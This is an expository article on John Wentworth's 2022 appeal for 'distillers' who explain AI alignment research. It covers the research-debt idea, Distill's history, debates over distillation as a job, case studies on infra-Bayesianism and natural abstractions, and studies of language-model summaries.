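# John Wentworth's "Call For Distillers" and the push to explain alignment research

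## The idea of research debt and the April 2022 post

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Much of its more theoretical work appears as long posts on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and some of these posts are hard to follow even for other researchers. On 4 April 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*, a short appeal for people to explain other researchers' work as a job. Contests, courses and paid fellowships followed, as did a dispute over whether such efforts could produce good explanations.

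LessWrong defines distillation as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. In this debate, the word means explaining existing research, and a distiller is someone who does this as a role. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for an unrelated technique, training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

### Research debt

Chris Olah and Shan Carter had already set out the idea behind the appeal in *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Olah helped found. They compare a field of research to a mountain. Newcomers climb it by learning what earlier researchers did, then add stones of their own at the top, which makes the climb longer for whoever comes next. Olah and Carter think good tutorials, reviews and textbooks would work like staircases and spare newcomers much of the climb, which people tend to regard as a rite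 of passage. They call the unnecessary part a debt, by analogy with the "technical debt" that programmers take on when they write software quickly and put off cleaning it up.

Olah and Carter describe four forms of research debt. The plainest is poor exposition, where nobody has explained an important idea well, so each reader has to struggle with it alone. Undigested ideas are ones their discoverers haven't yet polished, and they still lack the analogies and language that would make them easy. Bad abstractions and notation survive because a field gets stuck with whatever formalism came first, such as the convention that an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. The last form is noise, which means more papers than a researcher can easily filter or summarise, and Olah and Carter suspect that this is the main way experts feel the debt. They think research debt persists because it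 seems normal, since readers assume mediocre explanations are the best available and treat an excellent one as a fluke.

The essay also makes an economic argument about a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work. Each spends effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and effort *b* on understanding each colleague, for a total of *a* + *b*(N − 1). As the group grows, the effort each person spends explaining stays fixed, but the effort spent understanding colleagues rises. Past a certain size, people cope by specialising, and the field fragments. Putting more effort into explaining lowers *b*, which saves more time in larger groups. In a group of 50, ten extra hours of explaining by everyone saves time overall if it cuts the time needed to understand each colleague by a little over twelve minutes, compared with more than two and a half hours in a group of five.

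One author's effort can save much more time when there are many readers. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, and by the essay's estimate, saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in all.

That reasoning gives a rough test for any single explanation. If it takes E hours to write and saves each of N readers s hours, it is worth writing when N × s exceeds E. For example, with invented numbers, an explanation that takes 40 hours to write and saves each reader half an hour breaks even at 80 readers. With 200 readers it saves 100 hours, a net gain of 60, but with 50 it saves only 25, a net loss of 15. The time saved per reader matters as much as the number of readers. If the explanation saves those 200 readers only six minutes each, the total is 20 hours, half the time it took to write. Even with Olah's 100,000 readers, a 40-hour article would be a net loss if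 it saved each of them one second, though it would be a net gain at two seconds.

The test is crude. It treats everyone's hour as equally valuable, and it leaves out people who would have given up on the original but now understand it. Helping them may be the larger benefit. The test also assumes that the explanation is right, but a misleading one can make s negative.

Few researchers put work into explaining ideas, even though the benefit often outweighs the effort. Olah and Carter think this is mainly because researchers gain little by diverting energy from new results. They doubt that perverse incentives, such as wanting one's work to look difficult, motivate most good researchers. Many other people would like to do the explaining, but they have no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, because the field doesn't count their work as a real research contribution.

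Olah and Carter also stress that the work is difficult. A good explanation often transforms an idea, which they say can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. They therefore reject leaving the work to one textbook author, who would be spread too thin to polish every idea from scratch, or to less skilled non-experts, who could not do it.

### What Distill tried

Distill was an attempt to remedy research debt. DeepMind declared its support in a post, also titled *Distill*, that lists a journal, prizes and tools for making interactive essays. Distill accepted tutorials, reviews and primers as publications in their own right, in the hope that researchers would get ordinary academic credit for writing them.

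Distill announced prizes of about $10,000 each, to be awarded yearly from 2018 out of an initial endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $25,000 in March 2017. In its account of the grant, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, it said it hoped the prize would encourage a deeper understanding of how machine-learning systems work, and so make undesirable side effects less likely. The prize drew 59 submissions. Several were lecture series many hours long, which the editors had no good process for judging. In August 2018 Distill (2018) acknowledged that it had not yet awarded that year's prize and set Thanksgiving as the new target. It seems not to have announced a winner after that.

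By that August, the journal had more than a million readers and its papers averaged 23 citations each, but it had published only 12. Few researchers had the design skills that the format required, so the editors, all volunteers with research jobs, could spend 20 to 80 hours on a single submission.

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a pause of a year, possibly longer. The editors were burnt out from mentoring authors whom they might then have to reject and from failing to meet standards they could not sustain. They had also stopped believing in the plan, because they now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by a journal's name. They saw the main bottleneck as the labour each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design expertise it required. Distill now describes its hiatus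 as indefinite.

Distill's record is awkward for anyone who wants more distillation, because good explanations stayed scarce even though it offered prestige, prize money and a great deal of free editing. But its editors worked unpaid in their spare time, so its record doesn't show what people could do if explaining were their job.

### Wentworth's argument

Nine months later Wentworth asked for such people. He uses Olah and Carter's term and shares their belief that explaining deserves specialists, but he does not cite them, and it is unclear whether he had their essay in mind. Lizka's *Distillation and research debt* (2022) had recommended the essay to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 March, three weeks before his post, and a commenter on that forum's copy of the post also pointed to it. Olah and Carter focus mostly on the time readers lose, whereas Wentworth begins with the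 time the researcher loses.

Wentworth writes that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their results understandable, and that even those who are reasonably good at it need a long time, which delays publication. He gives the example of his own *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which came out about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics because explaining it took so much work.

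That post is about what makes a concept such as "pencil", or a quantity such as a gear's speed of rotation, a good summary of the world. Wentworth's answer is redundancy. You can estimate how fast a spinning gear turns from any small patch of its metal, so the information is present in many places. To make this precise, he imagines measuring many patches, then repeatedly discarding one measurement and redrawing it at random in a way that fits all the others. After a long time, this process still preserves the gear's rotation, because the remaining patches always determine it, but loses the jostling of individual atoms. He then argues that once you know what is preserved, distant parts of the system carry no further information about each other.

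Readers get the intuition first, then an example, then the theorem. Wentworth says he found them in nearly the reverse order. He noticed that an earlier theorem of his required redundancy, then devised the redrawing procedure, and arrived at the intuition last. A large part of a distiller's job would be to rebuild a result in an order that someone else can follow. Even after two months, Wentworth didn't think the explanation was especially good, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

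In March 2023 Erik, Leon and Lawrence took on some of that work in *Natural Abstractions*, which summarised Wentworth's whole line of research on the subject. They had checked their understanding with him in person. They found his claims scattered over many posts and stated so informally that a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a proven result. Their distillation included formal proofs of several of the theorems and a list of gaps in the theory. This fits Olah and Carter's view that distilling involves much more than polish.

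Wentworth is essentially arguing for a division of labour. His argument applies even to researchers who write beautifully, because explaining their work takes time away from research. A distiller therefore doesn't have to explain things better than the researcher could, as long as the field loses less research when the distiller does the explaining.

Suppose a researcher would need 60 hours to write up a result, while a distiller could do it in 40 after 10 hours of conversation with the researcher. The researcher saves 50 hours and the distiller spends 50, including the conversations. If a distiller's hour is worth less to the field than a researcher's, the arrangement is worthwhile even before anyone reads the write-up. If the conversations take 50 hours, the researcher saves only 10 hours while the distiller spends 90, and whether the arrangement is worthwhile then depends on how much the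 write-up helps readers.

### Two roles

Wentworth describes two versions of the distiller's job. An independent distiller works alone from published research. They explain the work's motivation and intended applications, invent new examples, reduce the argument to its key intuitive story, and show how that story relates to the applications. Wentworth expects the examples and the core story to be the hard part and to limit how much good distillation gets done.

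An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. Besides producing the same kind of explanations, this saves the researchers time, lets them specialise more, and gives outsiders a view of the research while it is under way. A good example or a clear intuition can also speed up the research itself. Wentworth thinks the limiting step for adjunct distillers is finding someone to work with.

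Wentworth lists demanding skills. A distiller has to come up with intuitive examples while reading or discussing a mathematical argument, extract its central story, and convey that story to a wider audience in words or drawings. The distiller must also do most of the work of bridging the communication gap, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to spend much effort on it. This skill was missing in the second set of invented numbers above. An adjunct needs to write decent things quickly and often, without too much perfectionism, and an independent distiller has to manage everything with little help.

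Wentworth's example of an existing independent distiller is Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining technical results and arguments. His example of an adjunct distiller is Mark Xu, who had worked with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano and written up some of their thinking. Wentworth says Miles aims at a more popular audience than the one he has in mind. He believed Xu was distilling on the way to doing technical research himself. Wentworth calls this a good strategy and expects it to be common, though he thinks long-term specialists will end up better at distillation. Xu had also done work closer to the independent role in *Intermittent Distillations* (Xu, 2021), which summarised a range of material relevant to AI safety over four instalments. He later described his job as alignment research at the Alignment Research Center. In April 2022, Wentworth could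 name people who distilled well, but his examples did not include a career specialist writing mainly for researchers.

### Getting started and getting paid

Wentworth advises would-be independent distillers to choose some research and start writing, though he warns that their first attempts may not be very good. Others can easily judge the output, so a few good pieces can support a grant application. The adjunct role takes more arranging. He recommends simply asking researchers and telling them plainly what they would gain, and says that asking works surprisingly well. Someone who wants to prove themselves first can distil a researcher's public work, or interview the researcher about one part of it and write that up, which also gives both a feel for working together.

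Wentworth says little about funding in the post. Olah and Carter had wanted reliable sources of employment for distillers; Wentworth suggests applying for grants, and gives the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund as examples. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lasted only seven more months. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that its staff resigned that November, saying it looked as if the fund would be unable to honour many of its committed grants. The Long-Term Future Fund lasted longer, but its managers have since decided to close it, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications from individuals with early-stage projects.

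## Whether explaining research should be a separate job

LessWrong's moderators promoted Wentworth's post. Few commenters disputed that alignment research needed better explanations, but several doubted that explaining it should be a separate job.

### The case for specialists

Wentworth's argument depends on distillers spending time so that researchers don't have to, which gets results out sooner. One person who distilled a mathematical post of his reported that understanding the mathematics took two or three hours and the whole job took about three days. Wentworth spent perhaps two hours reading drafts and talking it over.

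Wentworth spent only two hours on a distillation that took someone else three days, but he had already written and published the original, so the arrangement saved him no work. Any benefit had to be to readers. The distiller wasn't satisfied with the result, and thought it would be more useful to distil researchers who write less well than Wentworth. The arrangement works best when the distiller starts before the researcher has written anything up.

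One commenter suspected that a fairly large group of would-be alignment researchers would never be very good at research, and that many of them could do more good as distillers or teachers. *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a response to Olah and Carter's essay, was written by someone who had left academia because it didn't offer the kind of work they wanted, and who thought they could have succeeded in a field with room for distillers. They admitted that their enthusiasm was mostly self-interest. They also thought that repeatedly going over what is already known could lead to original research, so they didn't see explaining and research as fully separate.

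One commenter wanted an organisation to create a job for distillers, because an employer can offer mentorship and security that grant applicants don't get. Another said that the research organisation Rethink Priorities was hiring staff to do research and some distillation.

### Objections to the role

A researcher in the comments weakly disagreed that distillation is a different activity from original research. Researchers also read something, feel confused and eventually feel less confused, though they may not take the time to write down how they got there. Someone explaining a result may discover that it is wrong, and finding that out is original research. The commenter wanted grant-makers to credit good teaching material even when it is unoriginal, and wanted active researchers to consider pausing their own work to write some. They had spent much of the previous five months writing such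 material, and suspected they had learned more from writing it than anyone would from reading it.

If that is typical, it weakens Wentworth's argument. He treats the hours a researcher spends on a write-up as a burden someone else could take on, but the researcher would also give up what they learn by writing it. The commenter who wanted more people to become distillers offered a partial answer, which is that people can be better at either explaining or researching even if both draw on the same skills.

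Another commenter gave a reason specific to conceptual alignment research, which proceeds largely by argument. A distiller's job is easy to picture in mathematics, because the basic unit is a theorem, which may be badly written up but is hard to dispute. The commenter saw conceptual alignment research as more like a long, messy conversation across blogs, papers and talks, full of replies and retractions, and was less sure what distilling it would mean. Anyone who summarises such a conversation has to decide which version of a claim is current and which objections still stand, and so takes part in the argument. That makes the job harder and closer to research, but no less useful, since a newcomer has more trouble following a scattered argument than a finished proof.

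A mathematician objected to expecting less explanation from researchers themselves. This person works in arithmetic geometry, where the burden of explaining falls on the writer, and in enumerative geometry, where poor and incomplete explanations are standard. Enumerative geometers can sometimes move faster as a result, but they leave gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of pain later and miss critical points because nobody wrote the details down properly. The mathematician conceded that few colleagues would call this bad overall, and that the complaint was strictly about a lack of rigour, which in their experience often accompanies a lack of explanation.

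Another commenter doubted that anyone could come up with useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. If researchers always had these, they could simply write them down. But Wentworth found it slow work to explain his redundancy result, even once he had the rough mathematics.

Distillers might also be accused of plagiarism. One commenter had rewritten a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* in livelier language, crediting the original author with the ideas and structure, and had described the project on a Reddit forum for academics. Several people there called it stealing and said that anyone who considered it was unfit to be a graduate student. The commenter had also written of "publishing" the chapter, which many readers first took to mean in a journal. The commenter concluded that distillers should be extremely careful and perhaps keep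 their work private. Someone replied that academics generally like it when people try to understand their work, and that a sentence at the top naming the source would nearly always be enough. The risk seems small in alignment, where researchers have publicly asked for people to explain their work, and smaller still for an adjunct distiller, who has the researcher's agreement from the start.

Some people objected only to the word "distiller". Distilling a substance concentrates it, but a good explanation of a dense proof is usually longer than the proof, because it adds examples and diagrams and makes the same point in several ways. One commenter proposed "dilution & blending". Another preferred "pedagogy", which someone else found too broad because it also covers things like how long a lecture should run before a break. "Explainer" had some support. One person defended "distiller", picturing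 someone who boils off the jargon and leaves the main ideas.

One critic of the word asked whether alignment researchers thought they had discovered a secret activity unknown to other fields. An unfamiliar name can also make it harder to find people who already do the work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Call For Distillers* suggested looking for technical writers from industry, especially those who had worked on complicated software.

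### Who would stay in the job

Even if explaining research should be a separate job, good distillers may be hard to attract and keep. The Effective Altruism Forum user grant argued that a good distiller needs very similar skills to a good researcher, so most people who could become good distillers become researchers instead, for the status or impact.

In the same comment, grant is more hopeful about beginners. A newcomer can write a good, if not great, distillation, and a senior researcher can check it for errors in much less time than it would take to write. Writing distillations also helps newcomers build and demonstrate skill, so grant proposes internships and fellowships devoted at least partly to distillation. These would produce explanations, but the people writing them would do so only temporarily.

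Mark Xu, Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller, fits the pattern, since he later worked as an alignment researcher. But this is weak evidence, because it is only one career and Wentworth had already predicted it. Rob Miles is a counterexample, since he kept explaining research.

The disagreement depends on how often people who explain mathematics well are also good at producing it. If they nearly always are, a field that rewards research more will keep losing its distillers to research. But if many people are good at only one of the two, there should be a pool of people for whom explaining is the best job available.

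### Wentworth's three-person teams

Wentworth thinks the abilities seldom occur in the same person, and he designed a training scheme around that belief. In summer 2022 he mentored at SERI MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers that began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. He put his participants into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator" (a combined distiller and facilitator).

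Wentworth argues in *MATS Models* that theory and experiment have to go together, because there are far too many possible theories to search without data and far too many possible experiments to run without a theory to narrow them down. He finds it hard to recruit people who are strong in even two of theory, experiment and writing, so he gives each to a different person. He stops at three people because in a larger group someone usually ends up just watching.

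The distillitator's first task is to help the theorist think. Following the alignment researcher Nate Soares, Wentworth claims that the hard step in theory is turning a vague intuition into something precise enough to prove, and that this step involves at most two people, the second of whom should only facilitate. The facilitator asks for examples, summarises what they have understood and restates the argument. They don't suggest solutions or add ideas, because the theorist's half-formed intuition is fragile and can easily be replaced by somebody else's.

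Wentworth illustrates this with a party. To get ten people into one room on one night, the host has to send them all the same time and place. Whenever the host says something abstract, the facilitator asks what it corresponds to physically. Then the facilitator has the host repeat the general claim slowly, and asks what kind of thing each part of it is. They arrive at the claim that a system can steer the world into a narrow range of outcomes only if its actions consistently point in the same direction, and then try to put that into mathematics. Wentworth says almost no facilitators are annoying enough about demanding examples.

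The distillitator also writes up the team's work. Eli Tyre, who coined the name, had in mind someone who could both distil research and run "double crux" conversations, in which two people who disagree look for an underlying question whose answer would change both their minds. Wentworth thinks both tasks mostly take the same skill, which is keeping an accurate picture of what another person is thinking. A facilitator asks the speaker for an example to check their own understanding, and the same example later helps readers understand the idea.

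This version of the role concedes much to the commenters who thought explaining was part of research. The distillitator is present while the theorist develops the theory. Wentworth also wanted everyone to do everyone else's job some of the time, with each person responsible for their own role's tasks only when nobody else was doing them. This arrangement also partly answers the mathematician's objection, because the theorist still has to explain the idea at length and answer questions about it.

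It is unknown whether the teams did better research than they would have done otherwise. *MATS Models* describes the design but reports no results. Wentworth says people reported getting a lot out of doing the workshops once, but that he had no idea whether the skills would last. The training took three weeks of a three-month programme, and he thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own.

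Wentworth's next group, late in 2022, spent six weeks practising experiment, writing and theory in turn. Rohan, a participant, described the course in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. In the writing week, each person wrote a distillation of a mathematical topic slightly beyond their grasp, and a partner described what they pictured while reading the draft. Rohan found this useful for spotting bad explanations, but spent most of the week learning the topic and never finished the piece. The exercise helped Rohan but produced nothing for outside readers, which is roughly what one would expect if the writer gets most of the benefit.

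### Infra-Bayesianism

The dispute is easier to judge in the case of infra-Bayesianism, a difficult theory that people have spent years trying to explain. It is a mathematical theory of how to learn and make decisions when the truth may not be among the possibilities you started with. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in, but the guarantees that this will work generally require one of the hypotheses to be true. The real world is too complicated for any reasoner to be sure of that.

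Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains the idea with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob wins $1.10 if he bets correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, so the bet looks favourable. But Omega predicts the answers and Bob's guesses, and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both only a quarter of the time, so he loses three rounds in four and, on average, about 48 cents a round. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, considers a whole set of probability distributions, including some in which Omega chooses against her, and judges each option by its worst expected result. That result is a loss if she bets and zero if she doesn't, so she refuses.

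The first full presentation of the theory, in August 2020, was much harder to follow. In March 2022, twelve days before Wentworth's appeal, Abram, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to help communicate it. Abram thought the theory very promising, but several people had given up on the existing posts. Abram had carefully worked through the first three more than once and still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence. The job would probably involve re-explaining the theory from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises. A commenter on Wentworth's post said this was effectively a job for an adjunct distiller.

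Applicants for the advertised job needed good judgement about explaining mathematics and the ability to fully understand the theory, which draws on topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. Anyone who qualified could probably have done research, as one would expect from the selection argument. One reader with a mathematics background pointed out that pay would matter to people who weren't already convinced that the theory was worth their time.

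An exchange under the advertisement shows why such a person would need access to the theory's developers. A reader had no idea what one of the theory's central objects was "in words". Someone replied that it generalises a set of probability distributions, and that the generalisation is needed because you can't simply update every distribution in the set on new evidence, but they had forgotten why. One of the developers then explained that someone who updated that way would make different choices from the ones they would have planned in advance. The developer also doubted the reply's claim that the theory's guarantees depended on having a good rule for updating.

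The advertisement led to a hire who produced some work, according to a later reply. By the end of 2025 there had been at least ten attempts to introduce infra-Bayesianism, including a podcast episode, a video series and a set of exercises. LessWrong's topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* lists them among the research posts. Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) wrote the exercises, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, for people who wanted to learn the theory well enough to develop their own proofs. Diffractor had also written much of the original sequence.

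In March 2023, in *$500 Bounty/Contest*, Wentworth offered a prize for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in terms of game theory. He suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent was just an ordinary agent that imagines an adversary choosing the worst case, and that the measure theory hid this. Most of the prize went to David Matolcsi for an explanation without mathematics, which Wentworth called the best conceptual account he had seen. Matolcsi already knew the theory well. Two months earlier he had published a long, mostly critical review of it, and on the same day as the explanation he posted an argument that one of the theory's consequences was a problem.

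Gelb's introduction comes closest to the job Abram advertised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, commissioned it, and Gelb continued the work at a research group called CORAL. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda led to the theory, contributed comments and mathematical examples. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* collects the introduction's five parts, published between May and December 2025, and four posts of proofs. The original sequence's opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, now says that its notation is obsolete and refers beginners to Gelb's introduction.

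That is a point in favour of paying someone to explain research, though Gelb also benefited from writing after the theory had changed. A distiller who explained the 2020 version would have used notation that its developers later dropped. The commenter who saw alignment research as an unfinished conversation was describing conceptual work, but mathematical work has the same difficulty.

### Natural abstractions

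The 2023 distillation of Wentworth's own work on natural abstractions is the clearest case of explaining and doing research at the same time. Erik and colleagues began by separating two claims that people sometimes conflate. One is that many different minds, human or artificial, learn similar abstractions. The other is that Wentworth's mathematics of redundant information describes those abstractions well. Either could be true without the other, so a reader who conflates them might wrongly take evidence that neural networks learn human-like concepts as support for the mathematics.

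They also found that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth basically agreed, saying that in one place he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. For a while he had assumed, based on intuitions about physics, that if exact constraints fix what an abstraction preserves, a few numbers are enough to summarise it. Looking back, he thought this was arguably not true in general.

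So the distillation led the original researcher to withdraw part of what he had said. It is hard to say how much explaining the work contributed to this, because Erik and colleagues also set out to criticise it. But they had written formal proofs too, and writing proofs shows where an argument is incomplete. A distiller who wrote well but couldn't attempt the proofs might easily have repeated the overstated claim in clearer prose.

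## Whether encouragement and prizes produce good explanations

People who agreed that alignment research needed better explanations disagreed about how to get them. In May 2022, Issa Rice argued on LessWrong that Wentworth's appeal and a recent post announcing a distillation contest were based on mistaken assumptions about how people come to explain things well.

Rice compares four strategies: encouraging people to write explanations, paying them to, having good explainers mentor others, and studying exposition as a science. Each is the best choice only under certain conditions. Encouragement works if plenty of people could already explain well, or could teach themselves by practising, and just need a push. Paying people works if such people exist but have no reason to spend time explaining. It can also work when great explainers are rare, if funders can identify them. Mentorship needs only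 a few skilled people, provided they can pass the skill on in person. Studying exposition makes most sense if even the best explainers don't know how they do it.

Rice thinks the last of these is closest to the truth. On this view, exposition depends heavily on taste and is hard to learn alone, and basically nobody can do it reliably. Rice therefore predicted that relying mainly on encouragement and money would produce "a bunch of mediocre explanations", but considered both worth having as side strategies. Rice thought the same of mentorship, but it reaches few people, and what mentors know about explaining stays within a small circle.

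Rice guesses that explaining is like writing mathematical proofs. Bright high-school students write terrible proofs, but a university course or a few textbooks will reliably fix that. They mostly write terrible explanations too, but there is no course that teaches them to do better. A commenter asked whether the theory of education already covered this. Someone replied that teaching is much easier, because a teacher can notice a student's confusion and respond, while a piece of exposition has to be clear without that feedback.

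Another commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, strongly agreed with Rice. (Rice offered the commenter a draft of a follow-up post and later thanked Shimi in it for comments.) The commenter said that most distillation on the site, including a fair amount of their own, had been useful as a learning exercise but "completely useless for most other people". This is one person's impression from the early days of the push. If it was right, the usual reason for funding explanations fails, because they save each reader almost no time, however many readers there are.

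### Whether funders can spot a good explainer

Wentworth endorsed the criticism. He said his appeal had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but that it hadn't addressed the main bottleneck to good distillations. But he thought Rice had undersold the option of paying the few great explainers. Funders should find them unusually easy to identify, he argued, because their output is public and judging it takes relatively little expertise. He saw the main trap as the illusion of transparency, in which readers wrongly feel they have understood. He thought readers could mostly avoid it by using their new understanding for something.

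Experiments on other kinds of explanation suggest that this trap is serious. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave summaries of medical reviews to 50 people without medical training. The readers rated each summary on nine qualities, such as simplicity and how well it explained unfamiliar concepts, and answered questions about its content. The ratings had almost no correlation with scores on those questions (at most 0.08 in either direction). With 50 readers, the study could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one.

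Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found a similar mismatch. Readers rated summaries by people and by language models about equally, but understood the human ones better. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an older finding by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil that people believe they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it in detail.

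These were mostly lay readers, and alignment researchers may be better at noticing when they don't understand something. But the results count against any scheme that pays for explanations according to how much people like them. One commenter on Wentworth's appeal had suggested such a scheme, with set payments for distillations that reached 10, 25 or 50 points of karma, the score a post gets from readers' votes.

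Expert judges can check that an explanation is correct, but because they already know the material, they can't easily tell whether it would have taught them anything. Another of Rice's commenters warned that a writer who can't put themselves in a beginner's position will produce texts that every expert thinks are fantastic but beginners still don't understand. Distill's editors had expertise and prize money, and still struggled to judge their submissions.

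Wentworth's claim therefore holds for a funder who gives readers a problem to solve afterwards, but looks doubtful for one who just reads the entries. A commenter sketched a market built on such tests, in which testers would reward the students who did best at some skill, and students would reward the explanations that had helped them. The commenter added that people might cheat by bribing testers to set questions that favoured a particular explanation.

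### Exposition as a science

Rice's follow-up, *Exposition as science*, is a list of ideas for making progress, which Rice admits is disorganised. One is to pick a genre and try to produce the best example of it ever written. In March 2020 Rice had started a blog of solutions to *Analysis I*, an undergraduate textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, and got through about a third of the exercises. Rice added a section on how to think about each exercise, gave alternative proofs, opened a comment section for questions and paid for an independent review. None of this was hard to think of, and Rice came away thinking that people don't much care about making solutions manuals good.

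The most developed idea is Rice's, on the Learning Subwiki page *Examples in mathematics*. Learners often have an intuition about a concept that differs from its definition, so there are four kinds of case to show them. For instance, a function assigns to each object in one set exactly one object in another, but a beginner may think of a function as anything given by a formula.

| | Is a function | Is not a function |
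|---|---|---|
| **Looks like one to the learner** | Obvious example: square a number. | Surprising non-example: take the numerator of a fraction. 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, but the rule gives 1 for one and 2 for the other. |
| **Doesn't look like one** | Surprising example: give 1 if a computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. Every program does one or the other, even though no general method can work out which. | Obvious non-example: divide 1 by any number, including zero. Most learners know that 1/0 has no value. |

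The two surprising cases correct the learner's mistake. Someone who has seen only the squaring rule can go on believing that functions are formulas, because that example also fits the wrong idea. The wiki page compares this to testing software, where a programmer checks odd inputs as well as ordinary ones. In Rice's experience, most textbooks stick to obvious examples and sometimes add a surprising non-example. Good students look for the other kinds themselves, and Rice wants explainers to provide them for everyone else.

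Unlike the advice to "be clearer", the method gives a writer something definite to check. But Rice doesn't test whether students who see all four kinds learn more. The method also needs an exact definition to compare the intuition with, so it suits Wentworth's theorems about redundancy or the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism better than conceptual arguments, where people may still disagree about what the central term means.

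Rice also suggests that a new way of looking at a subject can make new explanations possible, as when Sheldon Axler rebuilt linear algebra so that determinants, which many courses introduce early, come as late as possible. Rice thinks a writer can get all the small techniques right and still miss a change like this, and wonders whether finding one is a job for explainers, researchers or both. Rice also suggests explicitly modeling what readers can hold in memory and which misunderstandings they could easily fall into, then planning the text around that.

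Watching readers is an easier way to find out what they think. A commenter on Wentworth's appeal suggested sitting beside someone from the target audience, or joining them on a video call, while they read a draft and think aloud. *How to Make Your Article Change People’s Minds or Actions?* recommends much the same and includes a sample advertisement offering $10 for a live review. It contrasts live reviews with guessing readers' objections in advance or asking a language model for its opinion. *User interviews for everything* suggests starting before the draft is written, by showing people an outline with its sections collapsed and seeing which ones they open.

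By watching someone read, the writer can see where they get stuck and fix those passages. A reader can also reach the end without getting stuck and still have the wrong idea, so the session should finish with a question they have to work out. The session might take an hour, a small addition to a distillation that took three days.

Nobody seems to have taken up Rice's programme as a whole. *Exposition as science* drew one comment on LessWrong, about an apparent Chinese translation. A commenter on the earlier post thought that Distill was already pursuing the strategy, but Distill had paused the year before. The closest later proposal is Oderinwale's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), an essay on the Topos Institute's website. Oderinwale calls for "cognitive compilers", tools that turn technical research into accessible forms, and treats Distill as an early one. Writers could reduce the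 labour by sharing and reusing interactive diagrams and other components, and by letting readers edit explanations together, as on Wikipedia. Oderinwale also wants projects to record how much readers' comprehension improves, so that funders can see what they are paying for.

That last suggestion is close to what Rice and Wentworth wanted, but it too is only a proposal. Much of the recent experimental work on whether explanations succeed comes from people studying language models.

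### Language models as explainers

Readers had raised this possibility in 2022. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Call For Distillers* asked when language models would be able to distil writing, especially the early LessWrong essays. Another thought it would be worth trying with GPT-3 even if it failed, since people would learn to recognise vacuous text. Under Rice's post, someone suggested building an AI to act as the teacher. A chatbot weakens the distinction between exposition and teaching, because it can answer each reader's questions without taking up the time of someone who knows the subject.

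People often like what models write. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific and technical fields preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The models had sometimes replaced terms such as "NP-hard", which has an exact meaning in computer science, with phrases that were easier to read but less precise. Experts then edited the output. Because ratings are a poor guide to comprehension, the preference is weak evidence of what those readers learned.

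Studies that tested comprehension have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues found that people learned more from human summaries than from AI-written ones. But in an experiment by Markowitz, described in PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists*, 250 people read both kinds and understood the AI-written ones better.

In a study by Chan and colleagues, 50 people each read three summaries that experts had written for the public. They then asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions about each of three other reviews, after which it wrote a summary for them. Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the chatbot and 9.03 with the experts' summaries. With the chatbot, 27 people did better and 13 did worse. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, and the two kinds of summary differed in length and style, so it is unclear how much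 of the gain came from personalising the text and how much from being able to ask questions.

A model's summary can also be clear but misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in one trial that became a claim about patients in general, or a finding that became a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries for a medical digest.

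Summaries by the three versions of Claude, however, did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they broadened claims. The count also includes any broadening, even one that the evidence would support, and newer models have replaced all those tested. But this type of error would be especially harmful in alignment research, where conjectures such as Wentworth's about natural abstractions can already be mistaken for proven results.

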